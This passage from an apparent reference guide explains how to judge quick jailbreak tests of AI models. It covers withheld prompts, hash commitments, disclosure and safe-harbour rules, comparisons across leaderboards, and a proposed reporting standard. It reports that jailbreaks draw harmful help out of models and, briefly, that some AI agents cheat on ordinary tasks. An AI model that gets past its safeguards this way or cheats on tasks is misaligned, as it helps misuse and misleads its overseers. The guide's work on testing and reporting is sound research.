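Withholding prompts out of caution is also usually temporary. A cautious tester tells the developer promptly and can say what would have to happen before publishing the prompts. A tester who still withholds them a year after the developer has fixed the problem, and sells a product that uses them, is probably protecting the product. That doesn't make the result wrong, and many testers will have both motives.

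### The report that one outsider read

Amazon kept its report on Fable 5 private, even after it had led to export controls. Katie Moussouris wrote on Luta Security's site that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the report. The public debate therefore relied on her summary and Anthropic's, and Anthropic had shown her the report.

These summaries gave readers good reason to believe that Fable 5 had refused a request in one wording and done much of the same work in another. Both accounts agreed on this, and Anthropic had no reason to invent a failure of its own product. The claim that the failure was harmless had weaker support. Moussouris was well qualified to judge the outputs, and Anthropic's comparison with older models also supported the claim, but readers couldn't inspect any of the material. They also couldn't know how many attempts Amazon's researchers had made or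 whether the examples in the report were typical.

Even the cause of the controls was disputed. 0DIN blamed a viral jailbreak by a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator. Anthropic said the government acted after learning of Amazon's report. Anthropic's account is more credible because it had spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with officials.

Moussouris described the request closely enough for others to try something similar, but by then Anthropic had switched the model off. It came back with a classifier that blocked the technique, so the public never again had access to the system Amazon had tested. A tester who wants someone else to confirm a result should arrange that before the developer fixes the flaw.

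CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also tested both versions. According to Anthropic, its researchers agreed that the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary had issued the controls, so it had no obvious motive to flatter the company. But Anthropic reported CAISI's verdict without any figures, and it didn't publish the prompts behind its own claim that the new classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. That figure would be much less impressive if it covered only Amazon's wording rather than new variations on the request.

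### The technique that Pliny withheld

In late July 2026, Pliny announced a jailbreak technique that supposedly worked on all the leading models, and withheld it for a disclosure period to give developers time to respond.

Pliny had a long record of jailbreaks, so it was reasonable to believe that the technique had some effect on at least some models. But Anthropic had disputed Pliny's launch-week jailbreak of Fable 5, SecurityWeek reported. The claim about "all leading models" was also much broader, and readers couldn't check how often the technique worked on each model or whether the answers were useful.

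Several later findings bear on the claim, though none of them settles it:

- On 29 July, FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had withstood every attack. FAR.AI built its attacks from publicly available techniques, so a new and secret one could have worked where they failed.
- On 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, mentioned a recent universal jailbreak that had drawn help with cyberattacks out of GPT-5.6 Sol. If it was Pliny's, it confirms part of the claim. If it was somebody else's, it at least shows that such a thing was possible for one of the two models that had withstood FAR.AI.
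- On 22 September, Anthropic reported in the system card for a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, that it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in its cybersecurity tests. The technique may not have worked on this model, or Anthropic may have fixed the weakness, or it may have rated the technique below critical, since secrecy lowers a jailbreak's score on the company's draft severity scale.

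By autumn, a reader could believe that such a technique probably existed for some models, but still had no good reason to think it worked on all of them. Software researchers usually wait 90 days before publishing, and that period would have ended in late October. If a disclosure period ends and the tester releases nothing, readers should trust the claim less than they did at the start, unless the developers asked for more time.

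### What each compromise lets others check

| What the tester does | What others can check | What readers still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the developer and publishes after a delay | Eventually the whole test, though often on a system that has changed | Everything, until the delay ends |
| Has a third party rerun the test | The third party can check the attack and its success rate | The third party's competence and independence |
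| Publishes a cryptographic hash of the prompts in advance | Later, that the prompts existed on that date and haven't changed | That the attack works |
| Publishes everything except the attack | The choice of requests, the scoring rules and the counts | That the attack produced the outputs |
| Publishes a harmless equivalent | That the weakness exists | That it extends to dangerous requests |

Withholding the prompts for a few months suits quick tests, because the tester can still publish the finding and the counts on launch day, when companies are deciding whether to use the model. A delay works badly when one technique affects several developers, because the slowest to fix it may still be exposed when the prompts come out. It doesn't work for downloaded weights, because the developer can't fix copies that people already have.

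While the attack is still secret, a rerun by a third party provides the strongest evidence, especially if the third party adds its own requests. Suppose a tester reports that a jailbreak worked on 45 of 50 requests. A university group reruns it on 20 of these, chosen at random, and on 20 new ones about the same topics. It works on 18 of the old requests and 7 of the new ones. The tester's figure was accurate, but the jailbreak worked much better on those 50 requests than on similar ones, so it was less universal than it looked.

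If the tester publishes everything except the attack, readers can judge whether the requests were harmful, see how the model responds to them without a jailbreak, and check that the totals add up. Redacted outputs are weaker evidence, because the blacked-out parts may have been nonsense. The paper on Scots Gaelic jailbreaks printed only the beginning of an answer, so its readers couldn't tell whether the rest was nonsense either. Someone independent should therefore read the full text before the tester redacts it.

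A tester can demonstrate a weakness by publishing a harmless equivalent of the dangerous prompt. For example, the tester could put a made-up password in the system prompt, order the model to keep it secret, and publish a prompt that extracts it, which anyone could repeat. But if that prompt contains a reusable technique, readers can swap in a dangerous request, so the tester has still published the attack. The demonstration also can't show that the technique would get past a filter that screens for weapons, because a password wouldn't trigger that filter. This method is most useful for explaining a weakness that the developer has already fixed.

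### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one. For example, SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" into 64 characters beginning d7a8fbb307d78094. If a full stop is added to the sentence, the hash begins ef537f25c895bfa7. Nobody can run SHA-256 backwards to recover the sentence, and there is no publicly known way to construct two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

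A tester with 50 secret prompts could use it like this:

1. On 1 June, put the prompts, the scoring rules and a long random string into one file.
2. Compute the file's hash and post it somewhere that shows a date the tester can't alter.
3. Run the test and publish the results, without the prompts.
4. On 1 September, after the developer's fix, publish the file. Anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the one from June.

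The random string prevents readers from guessing the file's contents. HarmBench has only 400 text requests, so if the file contained just one of them and no random string, a reader could hash all 400 and see which one matched.

If the hashes match, the tester had exactly this file on 1 June and hasn't since removed an embarrassing request or loosened the scoring rules. The match doesn't show that the attack worked, that the published outputs came from the model, or how many attempts the tester made. A dishonest tester could also post hashes of ten files and later reveal only the one that fits the results, so readers should check for other hashes from the same source. The tester doesn't have to reveal the file, and the hash proves almost nothing until they do.

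A hash posted after the test shows only that the tester hasn't changed the file since. If the tester posts it before the model's release, it also shows that the tester didn't choose the requests by looking at that model's outputs, provided the tester had no early access. Anyone who expects to test a new model can prepare a list of requests and post its hash the week before the release.

It also helps to hash each prompt separately, with its own random string. The tester can then reveal the harmless prompts immediately and the rest later. If the tester publishes 50 hashes but only ever reveals 43 prompts, readers can see that seven are missing.

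### Where to report a jailbreak

In software security, researchers usually practice coordinated disclosure. They report a flaw privately to the maker, agree on a deadline, and publish once the fix is out or the deadline has passed. When a flaw affects several makers, a coordinator can help. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has done this since 1988, takes reports, contacts all the affected companies, and publishes an advisory when the fixes are ready, so no single company can bury the finding.

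AI developers have copied only parts of this system. As of August 2026, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks:

| Route | Who can use it | May the researcher publish? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic bounties for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | Accepted applicants who sign a non-disclosure agreement | Only with the developer's consent; Anthropic's terms cover even jailbreaks it has fixed |
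| Anthropic's cybersecurity programme for Fable 5, which pays nothing | Anyone | Yes, once they have agreed the timing; they may also tell other developers |
| Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Their vulnerability programmes, where they have them, exclude jailbreaks | – |

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the safety email address that SpaceXAI gives for problems with its models. He included redacted evidence of instructions for a chemical weapon but got only an automated reply. Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for jailbreaks because the fixes take long-term work across several fields. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some defences can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks, and Anthropic's fix for Amazon's technique took less than three weeks.

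The non-disclosure agreements give testers a reason to stay silent besides caution and profit. Someone who submits a jailbreak to one of these bounties may never be able to publish the result, and it may be unclear whether they can warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. A tester who means to publish should read the terms before submitting anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose agreements that keep the full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but let researchers describe the work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want an independent clearinghouse to grade jailbreaks, alert every affected developer and publish how long fixes take. Gleave's organization tests models for developers and governments, so he has first-hand experience and a stake in how such a system works.

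A more modest proposal already exists as software. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents. Only three accept anonymous reports. The shortest form has 7 fields and the longest 53. Most ask for the model's name but not the version or access route, which developers say they need to fix a problem. Only CERT and Google ask whether the reporter has already gone public, although that largely determines how urgent the fix is.

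FLARE-AI replaces these with a single form that has six required fields. Reporters can download the finished report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases. Like the 2025 paper by Longpre and others that it builds on, FLARE-AI counts any kind of flaw as reportable, not just security flaws. Longpre and colleagues developed it with feedback from 49 experts, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and had security researchers try it on real flaws. They haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes, and developers can still ignore a well-written report.

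The form redirects anyone whose report involves sexual images of children, because even possessing the evidence can be a crime. Quick testers should leave requests for such images out of their tests.

### The risk to the tester

Most jailbreak tests break the rules of the service being tested. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reviewed the policies of seven developers and found that the terms let developers close a researcher's account, often without giving a reason, or take legal action. They knew of researchers who had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. In the United States, a developer could try to sue under laws against unauthorized computer access or against bypassing copyright protection.

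Researchers told Longpre and colleagues that they were unsure whether to release prompts at all, and some shared findings only with close contacts, which makes the work harder to reproduce. This evidence comes from informal conversations among people who do this research, so it leaves out anyone already deterred by the risks of doing it.

The paper proposes that developers make two promises. A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the disclosure rules. A technical safe harbour is a promise not to close their accounts, with an independent appeal if an account is closed anyway. The company shouldn't be the only judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. Neither promise would protect a tester from criminal charges, which are up to the government.

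According to Stanford HAI's summary of the paper, none of the seven developers offered comprehensive protection, but OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) presented the idea to US policymakers.

The clearest later adoption came on 20 January 2026, when HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, introduced a standard safe harbour for AI research. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes it as a companion to the one HackerOne wrote for ordinary software in 2022. Companies that sign up promise to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to take legal action, and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim against them, and they can display a banner on their HackerOne profile, as CyberScoop reported. The safe harbour protects only people who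 test the systems of companies that adopt it. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still warned that safe harbours might not clearly cover jailbreaks, because many developers exclude jailbreaks from their security programmes.

Before starting, a tester should therefore check whether the developer has a safe harbour, whether it mentions jailbreaks or only security flaws, and whether it protects the tester's account as well as the tester. A promise not to sue does little for a tester who loses access halfway through a test, as Agarwal did at OpenAI. Testers should also save each day's outputs outside the service, because if the account is closed, the only record of the test can be lost.

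## Check the result against other tests of the same model

Readers who can't see a tester's prompts can still look for other tests of the same model. A second result is most useful when the two testers had little in common, because they are then unlikely to have made the same mistake.

### When agreement counts

Suppose a quick test has a 20% chance of wrongly calling a well-defended model weak. If two testers work in completely different ways, both will make that mistake about 4% of the time, and three testers will all make it less than 1% of the time. But if they all use the same judge, and half of the 20% comes from the judge misreading this model's answers, two testers will be wrong together about 11% of the time and three testers about 10%. The third test then barely reduces the chance of a shared mistake.

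Two teams that use the same judge can also report nearly the same wrong failure rate. If the judge's errors turn a true rate of 5% into 14%, both teams will report something near 14%, and each may cite the other as confirmation.

Tests that use the same list of requests can also share its errors. Harmless requests on a public list raise the failure rate in every test that uses it, and if a developer has trained its model on the list, the rate falls in all of them.

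Two tests that use the same list of requests can still differ. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024), a standing comparison of models, includes HarmBench's 400 requests. It sends them as written and grades the outputs with its own classifier, whereas Mazeika and colleagues wrapped them in 16 kinds of attack and used a different judge. Both tests are called HarmBench, but a model could do well on one and badly on the other without either result being wrong.

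Agreement within a single study needs the same scrutiny. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI tried random attacks and attacks chosen by an expert. Across ten combinations of model and topic, the two methods ranked the weak spots in nearly the same order (rank correlation 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match). FAR.AI concludes that experts exploit the same weaknesses more effectively rather than finding new ones. That may be true, but both methods used the same building blocks, requests and judge, which would make their results more similar anyway.

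Several news reports can also come from a single test. At least five outlets reported that DeepSeek's R1 had failed on everything in January 2025, and all of them got the result from Cisco.

### Three standing programmes

In 2026, three outside organisations started public comparisons that they intend to keep updating, so a quick tester no longer has to find a rival's one-off blog post to check results against.

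| | FAR.AI | Gray Swan | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 29 July 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 1 December 2026 |
| Models | 7 | 54 on chemical and biological misuse | 56 |
| Requests | 360, mostly new | Private | Four public sets and one of its own |
| What counts as a failure | One attack gets detailed answers to more than 75% of the requests in a domain | An attempt gets past the safeguards | The model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one |
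| Headline number | Cost of finding such an attack | Chance of a break within one attempt | Weighted mix of both kinds of success |

**FAR.AI** divided known jailbreak techniques into 67 building blocks, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. It ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by an experienced attacker through the developers' APIs. The requests concerned cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. It tried attacks that worked on at least half of those on 24 more, and used the full 72 only for attacks that also passed the second stage.

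| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | In 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than as prices. The zeros also don't rule out successful attacks. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true success rate could still be close to 0.3%, or 300,000 out of 100 million attacks. FAR.AI warns in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that finding no universal jailbreak in its test doesn't certify a model as secure.

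The judge's errors make the zeros even less certain. FAR.AI's staff hand-labelled 600 outputs and found that the judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless ones and missed 23.6% of the real successes. At those rates, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology, where the judge missed a third of the successes, even an attack that always worked would score only 67% on average.

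The judge probably misses fewer successes when an attack works well. The same judge counted ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3, an older model, and none for Grok 4.5. But a zero in biology is weaker evidence than a zero for cyberattacks, where the judge missed only 11% of successes. The judge was also built on a small OpenAI model, so it would be good to confirm the result for GPT-5.6 Sol with a different judge.

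None of this is likely to erase the gap between the top two models and the bottom two, because the same judge graded all four.

FAR.AI describes itself as an independent nonprofit, and its announcement doesn't name the leaderboard's funders. It tests models for developers and governments. It also has a policy interest in the result, since it suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet its Minimal Standard, the bar that the leaderboard measures.

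**Gray Swan**, which runs jailbreaking competitions, has a *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with a report on each of the 78 models tested. It covers cheating and manipulation as well as misuse. The company keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents readers from checking them.

Its attacks come from the competitions, in which people try to break models without knowing which ones they are. In the November 2026 round, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 157,308 (2.8%) succeeded. Only about a quarter of the participants ever succeeded. The company pays for these attacks with prizes, offering $300,000 in the contest it relaunched in October, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026).

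Gray Swan has business ties to the companies it grades. OpenAI used Gray Swan's platform to test GPT-5 before release. The tracker's changelog mentions a credit for Meta on the test for cheating, so Meta seems to have had some part in that test. The tracker also lists results for an Nvidia model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", which looks like a version with Gray Swan's own protection. The tracker has an independence policy, but results that Gray Swan has no stake in still deserve more weight.

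The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines five evaluations. One is named after FORTRESS, Scale AI's public test of requests that threaten national security or public safety. Another, built by Artificial Analysis, uses common jailbreak techniques. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, such as weapons, child abuse and self-harm, and leaves out areas like bias where people disagree about the right answer.

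Unlike the other two, it takes points off for refusing harmless requests, and this can reverse a ranking. In Agarwal's audit, Kimi K3 refused more unsafe requests on Moonshot's filtered service than on Together's servers, but it also refused most harmless ones. Anyone who counts only harmful answers will prefer Moonshot's service. With an average that counts refusals double, Moonshot's service gets 75 and Together's gets 90. (Those weights are an illustration, not the index's own.)

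The tracker and the index came out on the same day and aren't entirely separate efforts. The tracker's five "general" risk areas match, almost word for word, the five on the list of risks published with the index. Artificial Analysis says industry partners identified the harms of most concern. Nvidia and Microsoft, which both make models, helped develop the list, and Gray Swan and Cisco also supported it. This overlap doesn't mean that the tracker and the index share any requests or judges.

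The difference between FAR.AI's number and Gray Swan's can also reverse a ranking. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 attacks on two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| How the attacks do | Every attack works on 5% of requests | 30 attacks work on every request, the other 970 on none |
| Chance of a break per attempt | 5% | 3% |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 30 |

Model B looks safer by Gray Swan's measure and far worse by FAR.AI's, and both measures are valid. The chance of success per attempt matters more for casual misuse, but a determined attacker needs only one of the 30 attacks that always work.

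### Where the results agree and where they don't

A fair comparison needs the same version of the same model, and the programmes' headline figures don't offer one. FAR.AI's July edition ends with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gray Swan's newest reports are about models from November:

| Model | Break within one attempt, chemical | Break within one attempt, biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 1.4% | 2.9% |
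| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 5.7% | 6.2% |

OpenAI comes out ahead of Google in both programmes, but the size of the gap differs. Google's rates here are two to four times OpenAI's, while FAR.AI found 231 expert-built universal jailbreaks for Google's model and none for OpenAI's. Google may have improved its safeguards between the two generations of models. The difference could also come from how the results were counted, since a low average can hide a few attacks that nearly always work.

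Comparing developers instead of models is risky because even one company's recent models can differ widely. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks in biology, where Grok 4.3 had ten, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. In Gray Swan's test of whether AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, the cheating rate was 8% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

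A model's position on Artificial Analysis's Safety Index can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's results, because the index score also includes harmless requests. The index's separate refusal rate is a closer comparison, but it counts refusals, while Gray Swan's figure counts successful attacks.

Other outsiders have tested some of the same versions as FAR.AI. 0DIN had working jailbreaks for both Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whereas FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either. These results can both be right, because a jailbreak can work well enough for 0DIN to count it without working on three quarters of the requests in a domain. Fable 5 also had its new cybersecurity classifier by the time FAR.AI tested it, in the week of 13 July.

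GPT-5.6 Sol also withstood FAR.AI's attacks but not the universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper and Gleave mentioned, probably because the leaderboard used only attacks fixed in advance. It left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers, which FAR.AI expects to work better against the strongest safeguards. When one tester finds a failure and another doesn't, the failure still happened, and the other result shows only that it wasn't easy to find by that method.

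The results of two tests of Kimi K3 differ more sharply. Agarwal's audit found that the model refused most unsafe requests even without Moonshot's filter. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the hacking tasks that the British and American government institutes gave it in July 2026. In one of ten attempts, it completed all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network.

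The simplest explanation is that the two tests measured different behavior. Agarwal sent the model written requests and checked whether it refused, while the institutes gave it tools and a target. A model can learn to refuse a request for malware and still carry out an attack one technical step at a time, especially when the exercise resembles legitimate security testing. Agarwal's results are more relevant to someone choosing K3 for a chatbot, and the institutes' results to someone worried about automated hacking.

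The joint assessment's comparisons are also easy to misread. The best American models completed 28.5 of the 32 steps on average and K3 completed 17, but the institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their maximum ability. The figures therefore compare hacking ability and don't show that the American products would help a hacker more, because the public versions have those safeguards on.

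### What became of the DeepSeek finding

Cisco's test of R1 can now be checked against two later tests, which used different requests and attacks. Neither tester was involved in Cisco's test.

| Date | Tester | DeepSeek model | Failure rate under attack | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Cisco | R1 | 100% | 26% for o1-preview, 36% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 96% for Llama 3.1 405B |
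| September 2025 | CAISI | R1-0528, an update of R1 | 94% | 8% for American reference models |
| May 2026 | FAR.AI | V4-Pro | 98–100% | 0% for the same requests without an attack |

Other tests also found a large gap between DeepSeek's model and the better-defended American ones. CAISI measured a gap of 86 points using a single common jailbreak, whereas Cisco had used an automated search. As a US agency, CAISI may not be neutral about a Chinese competitor, but unlike Cisco it doesn't sell guardrails. FAR.AI has neither conflict of interest. Three testers this different are unlikely to have made the same large error.

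Zhang's study of judges, which used plain requests, adds some support. DeepSeek V3 was the least safe of six models under every version of the grading prompt. FAR.AI provides practical evidence too, since it used a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro to draft the harmful requests for its leaderboard.

Cisco's exact 100% depends on its method, which reports a best-of-K rate with an unknown K, so a somewhat stronger model could also have reached 100% given enough attempts. CAISI's 94% falls within the 93–100% margin of error for Cisco's figure, but that margin doesn't account for CAISI using a different attack on an updated model.

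The size of the gap also depends on the method. Cisco's team first reported that R1 trailed o1-preview by 74 points, but in the follow-up paper the gap was 44 points.

Two common readings of the finding were less accurate. V4-Pro, at least, complied with harmful requests only under attack, which counts against reading "failed to block a single harmful prompt" to mean that DeepSeek's models answer anything they are asked. Llama's 96% was already a reason in January 2025 to doubt the other reading, that DeepSeek was uniquely weak. By July 2026, 77% of FAR.AI's expert-built attacks were universal on Grok 4.5, an American model.

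None of the later tests used the original R1 the way Cisco did. They support a conclusion about DeepSeek's models in general over 16 months, but they don't change the rate Cisco reported for R1 itself.

### Corrections are rare

No launch-week safety test of a major model seems to have been formally corrected or withdrawn. That is probably more because hardly anyone can check the tests than because they were right. The tester often withholds the prompts, the developer changes the safeguards within weeks, and by the time somebody has the money and access to repeat the work, the press is covering a newer model.

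The clearest failure to reproduce a jailbreak result comes from slower research. Souly and colleagues repeated the Scots Gaelic jailbreak, read the complete answers, and could not reproduce the reported result.

The new figure for o1-preview in the follow-up to Cisco's test is the closest thing to a correction among quick tests, and the testers found the difference themselves. In contrast, the developer, Anthropic, disputed the launch-week jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic has an obvious interest in doing so, but it also has records that outsiders lack.

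The standing programmes have made it somewhat easier to catch mistakes. FAR.AI sent its full report to the developers before publication so that they could point out factual errors, and established security researchers can ask for a copy. Its staff also rechecked every output where the judge and the human label disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts. Gray Swan's tracker has a form for reporting errors and a public list of changes. Official testers could do the same. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 was published on 23 July and is marked "Updated August 12, 2026", but it doesn't list the changes, so anyone who quoted it in July has to compare the two versions line by line.

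## A minimum reporting standard for quick tests

Testers usually had the details that their reports left out. Cisco's team knew how many times it tried each request on R1, and Tenable could have counted its failed conversations with GPT-5. Since August 2025, several groups have published standards for reporting AI evaluations, but none designed theirs for one-day jailbreak tests.

### What the existing standards cover

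Four sets of rules are worth borrowing from. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should disclose about tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators, released AEF-1 on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce, a nonprofit, founded and chairs the Forum. AI 800-2 is draft US government guidance that CAISI introduced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The fourth set is the four recommendations at the end of Chouldechova and colleagues' paper.

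| | Written for | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Developers writing model reports, and outsiders grading those reports | 28 criteria, from the threat a test addresses to how the developer interpreted the results | Voluntary; version 1, August 2025 |
| AEF-1 | Third-party evaluators with substantial access to a system | Access, time and computing power, freedom over methods and conclusions, openness, conflicts of interest | Voluntary; METR uses its checklist |
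| NIST AI 800-2 | Technical staff at developers, companies that deploy AI, and third-party evaluators | Choosing a benchmark, running it, analysing and reporting the results | Voluntary; initial public draft, comments closed 31 March 2026 |
| Chouldechova and colleagues | Anyone who publishes success rates for others to compare | Defining what a rate measures, making rates comparable, choosing requests that are really harmful, reporting judge errors for each model and jailbreak | Advice in a research paper |

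STREAM is the easiest to adapt. It has 28 criteria, but some apply only to human graders and others only to automated ones, so at most 23 apply to a test with one kind of grader. About a dozen suit a quick test almost unchanged, including the exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the number of test items and runs, and whether anyone compared the automated judge with human graders. Others make sense only for a developer, such as how long the company allowed for interpreting the results before release.

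One STREAM criterion is a statement of which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the danger. Quick testers almost never include one, though it would take them five minutes. A tester who writes it before the test can't decide afterwards that whatever happened was alarming.

STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test, so a bad test can score well if the developer describes it fully. Outsiders can apply STREAM without the developer's help. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares STREAM with three reports that developers published before the standard existed.

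AEF-1 is a worse fit because it presupposes an evaluator who already has enough access to be assessed, as Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*. A quick tester can send any prompt, which is the minimum access, but lacks the "sufficient time" that AEF-1 also calls for. The useful part of AEF-1 is its treatment of independence, though that has gaps.

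NIST's draft comes closest to what a quick tester can manage, because it recommends automated benchmarks particularly for organisations short of time, expertise or resources. But a benchmark has a fixed list of questions, whereas many launch-day testers change their attack after every refusal. CAISI expects to write guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later. The July 2026 guidance for third-party evaluators from the international network of government AI institutes (NAAIMES, 2026) also excludes red teaming and tests of safeguards.

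Chouldechova and colleagues come closest to the subject, since they wrote about jailbreak success rates. Their recommendations don't include a form to fill in. They also deliberately leave out existence proofs, so their recommendations don't help a tester who has one striking output.

### A short standard in two tiers

The standard below is this reference's own synthesis, and no organisation has adopted it. Testers who claim only that a failure can happen fill in the first eight items, while those who publish a rate or a ranking fill in all fourteen.

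| Item | What to report | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Every test** | | |
| 1. Configuration and date | Access route, model requested and model that answered, system prompt, settings, known filters, time | STREAM (version and safeguards) |
| 2. Output | The full text, or a redacted text that someone independent has read in full | STREAM (example item and response) |
| 3. Attempts | Every attempt at the published failure, including those that didn't work | STREAM (number of runs) |
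| 4. Repeat | What happened when the tester sent the same prompt again, counted separately | STREAM (number of runs) |
| 5. Subject check | Who judged the answer correct and usable, and what qualifies them | STREAM (description of graders) |
| 6. Available tools | What older models and a timed search produced with equal effort | STREAM (comparison point) |
| 7. Interests | What the tester sells, who paid, and recent or possible jobs | AEF-1 (conflicts of interest) |
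| 8. Withheld material | What is missing, who removed it, why, and who has seen it | STREAM (statement by a third party) |
| **Rates and rankings only** | | |
| 9. Source of requests | Where they came from, who checked that they were harmful, and when the list became final | Chouldechova and colleagues |
| 10. Counts | Requests, outputs and failures for each topic, and the rule for counting a failure | Chouldechova and colleagues |
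| 11. Repeats | Tries per request, the same for every model, and whether the rate is one-shot or best-of-K | Chouldechova and colleagues |
| 12. Intervals | A margin of error based on requests, not outputs | STREAM (uncertainty) |
| 13. Judge error | True and false positive rates for each model, from hand labels | Chouldechova and colleagues |
| 14. Controls | Plain requests if there is a jailbreak, harmless look-alikes, and another model if there is a ranking | STREAM (alternative conditions) |

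A tester always has the information for items 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8 on the day, so the report should always include them. The other items can be marked "not done" at first, provided the tester drops any claim that depends on the missing item. Without a comparison with available tools, for example, the report can't describe the answer as new help for criminals.

Testers should post items 9 to 11, along with the planned controls, before they run the test. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol aimed especially at small and medium-sized teams, includes this kind of preregistration because it exposes selective reporting. Testers may change the plan later if they record the change and the reason for it.

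**Interests.** This item should be broader than the AEF-1 checklist question on whether staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) reports that an evaluator at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates leading models, was discussing a job with Anthropic during an assessment of the company. METR could answer "No" to the checklist question despite those talks. It seems to have disclosed them anyway, since Bak-Coleman links to METR's disclosures, and AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose conflicts. But an evaluator who answered only the specific question could have left the talks out. The scientific journal *PNAS* counts interests from the previous 48 months, which would be a reasonable period here too.

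Quick testers more often have a product to sell, which they can disclose in a sentence such as "We sell a filter that blocks requests like these." They should also disclose any bug bounty, because a tester who finds nothing earns nothing. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, would bar those evaluators from taking any payment that depends on their findings. Bounty hunters are paid this way, but they needn't be banned from publishing if they tell readers about the bounty.

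**Withheld material.** The summary at the top of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a good example of how to report this, though the assessment was nothing like a quick test. METR names the company that removed material, quotes its reason, and says that most of the evidence METR found most informative is missing. It also lists the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can then decide how much to take on trust, which they couldn't do from redactions alone.

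McCaslin and colleagues recommend showing dangerous details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and printing that party's statement in the report. A quick tester may not find one in time, in which case the entry should be "nobody outside our team has seen the full output".

### A completed report

Suppose two employees of an email-security company test a chatbot, Model X, the day after its launch. They want to know how often it answers plain requests for scam material through the API, and whether a short system prompt changes that. They send 200 requests five times each in two configurations, producing 2,000 outputs, and label 200 of them by hand.

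| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Configuration and date | Developer's API, version x-2026-10-05, which also answered every request; default settings, no tools, fallback off; the API reported no filter blocks; 7 October 2026, 09:00–11:00 UTC. Configuration A had no system prompt. Configuration B had three sentences telling the model to refuse help with fraud, printed in full below |
| 2. Output | 20 harmful answers, with links and payment details blacked out |
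| 3. Attempts | 2,000, all counted. A trial run on ten other requests is not included |
| 4. Repeat | Five tries per request in each configuration, each in a new conversation |
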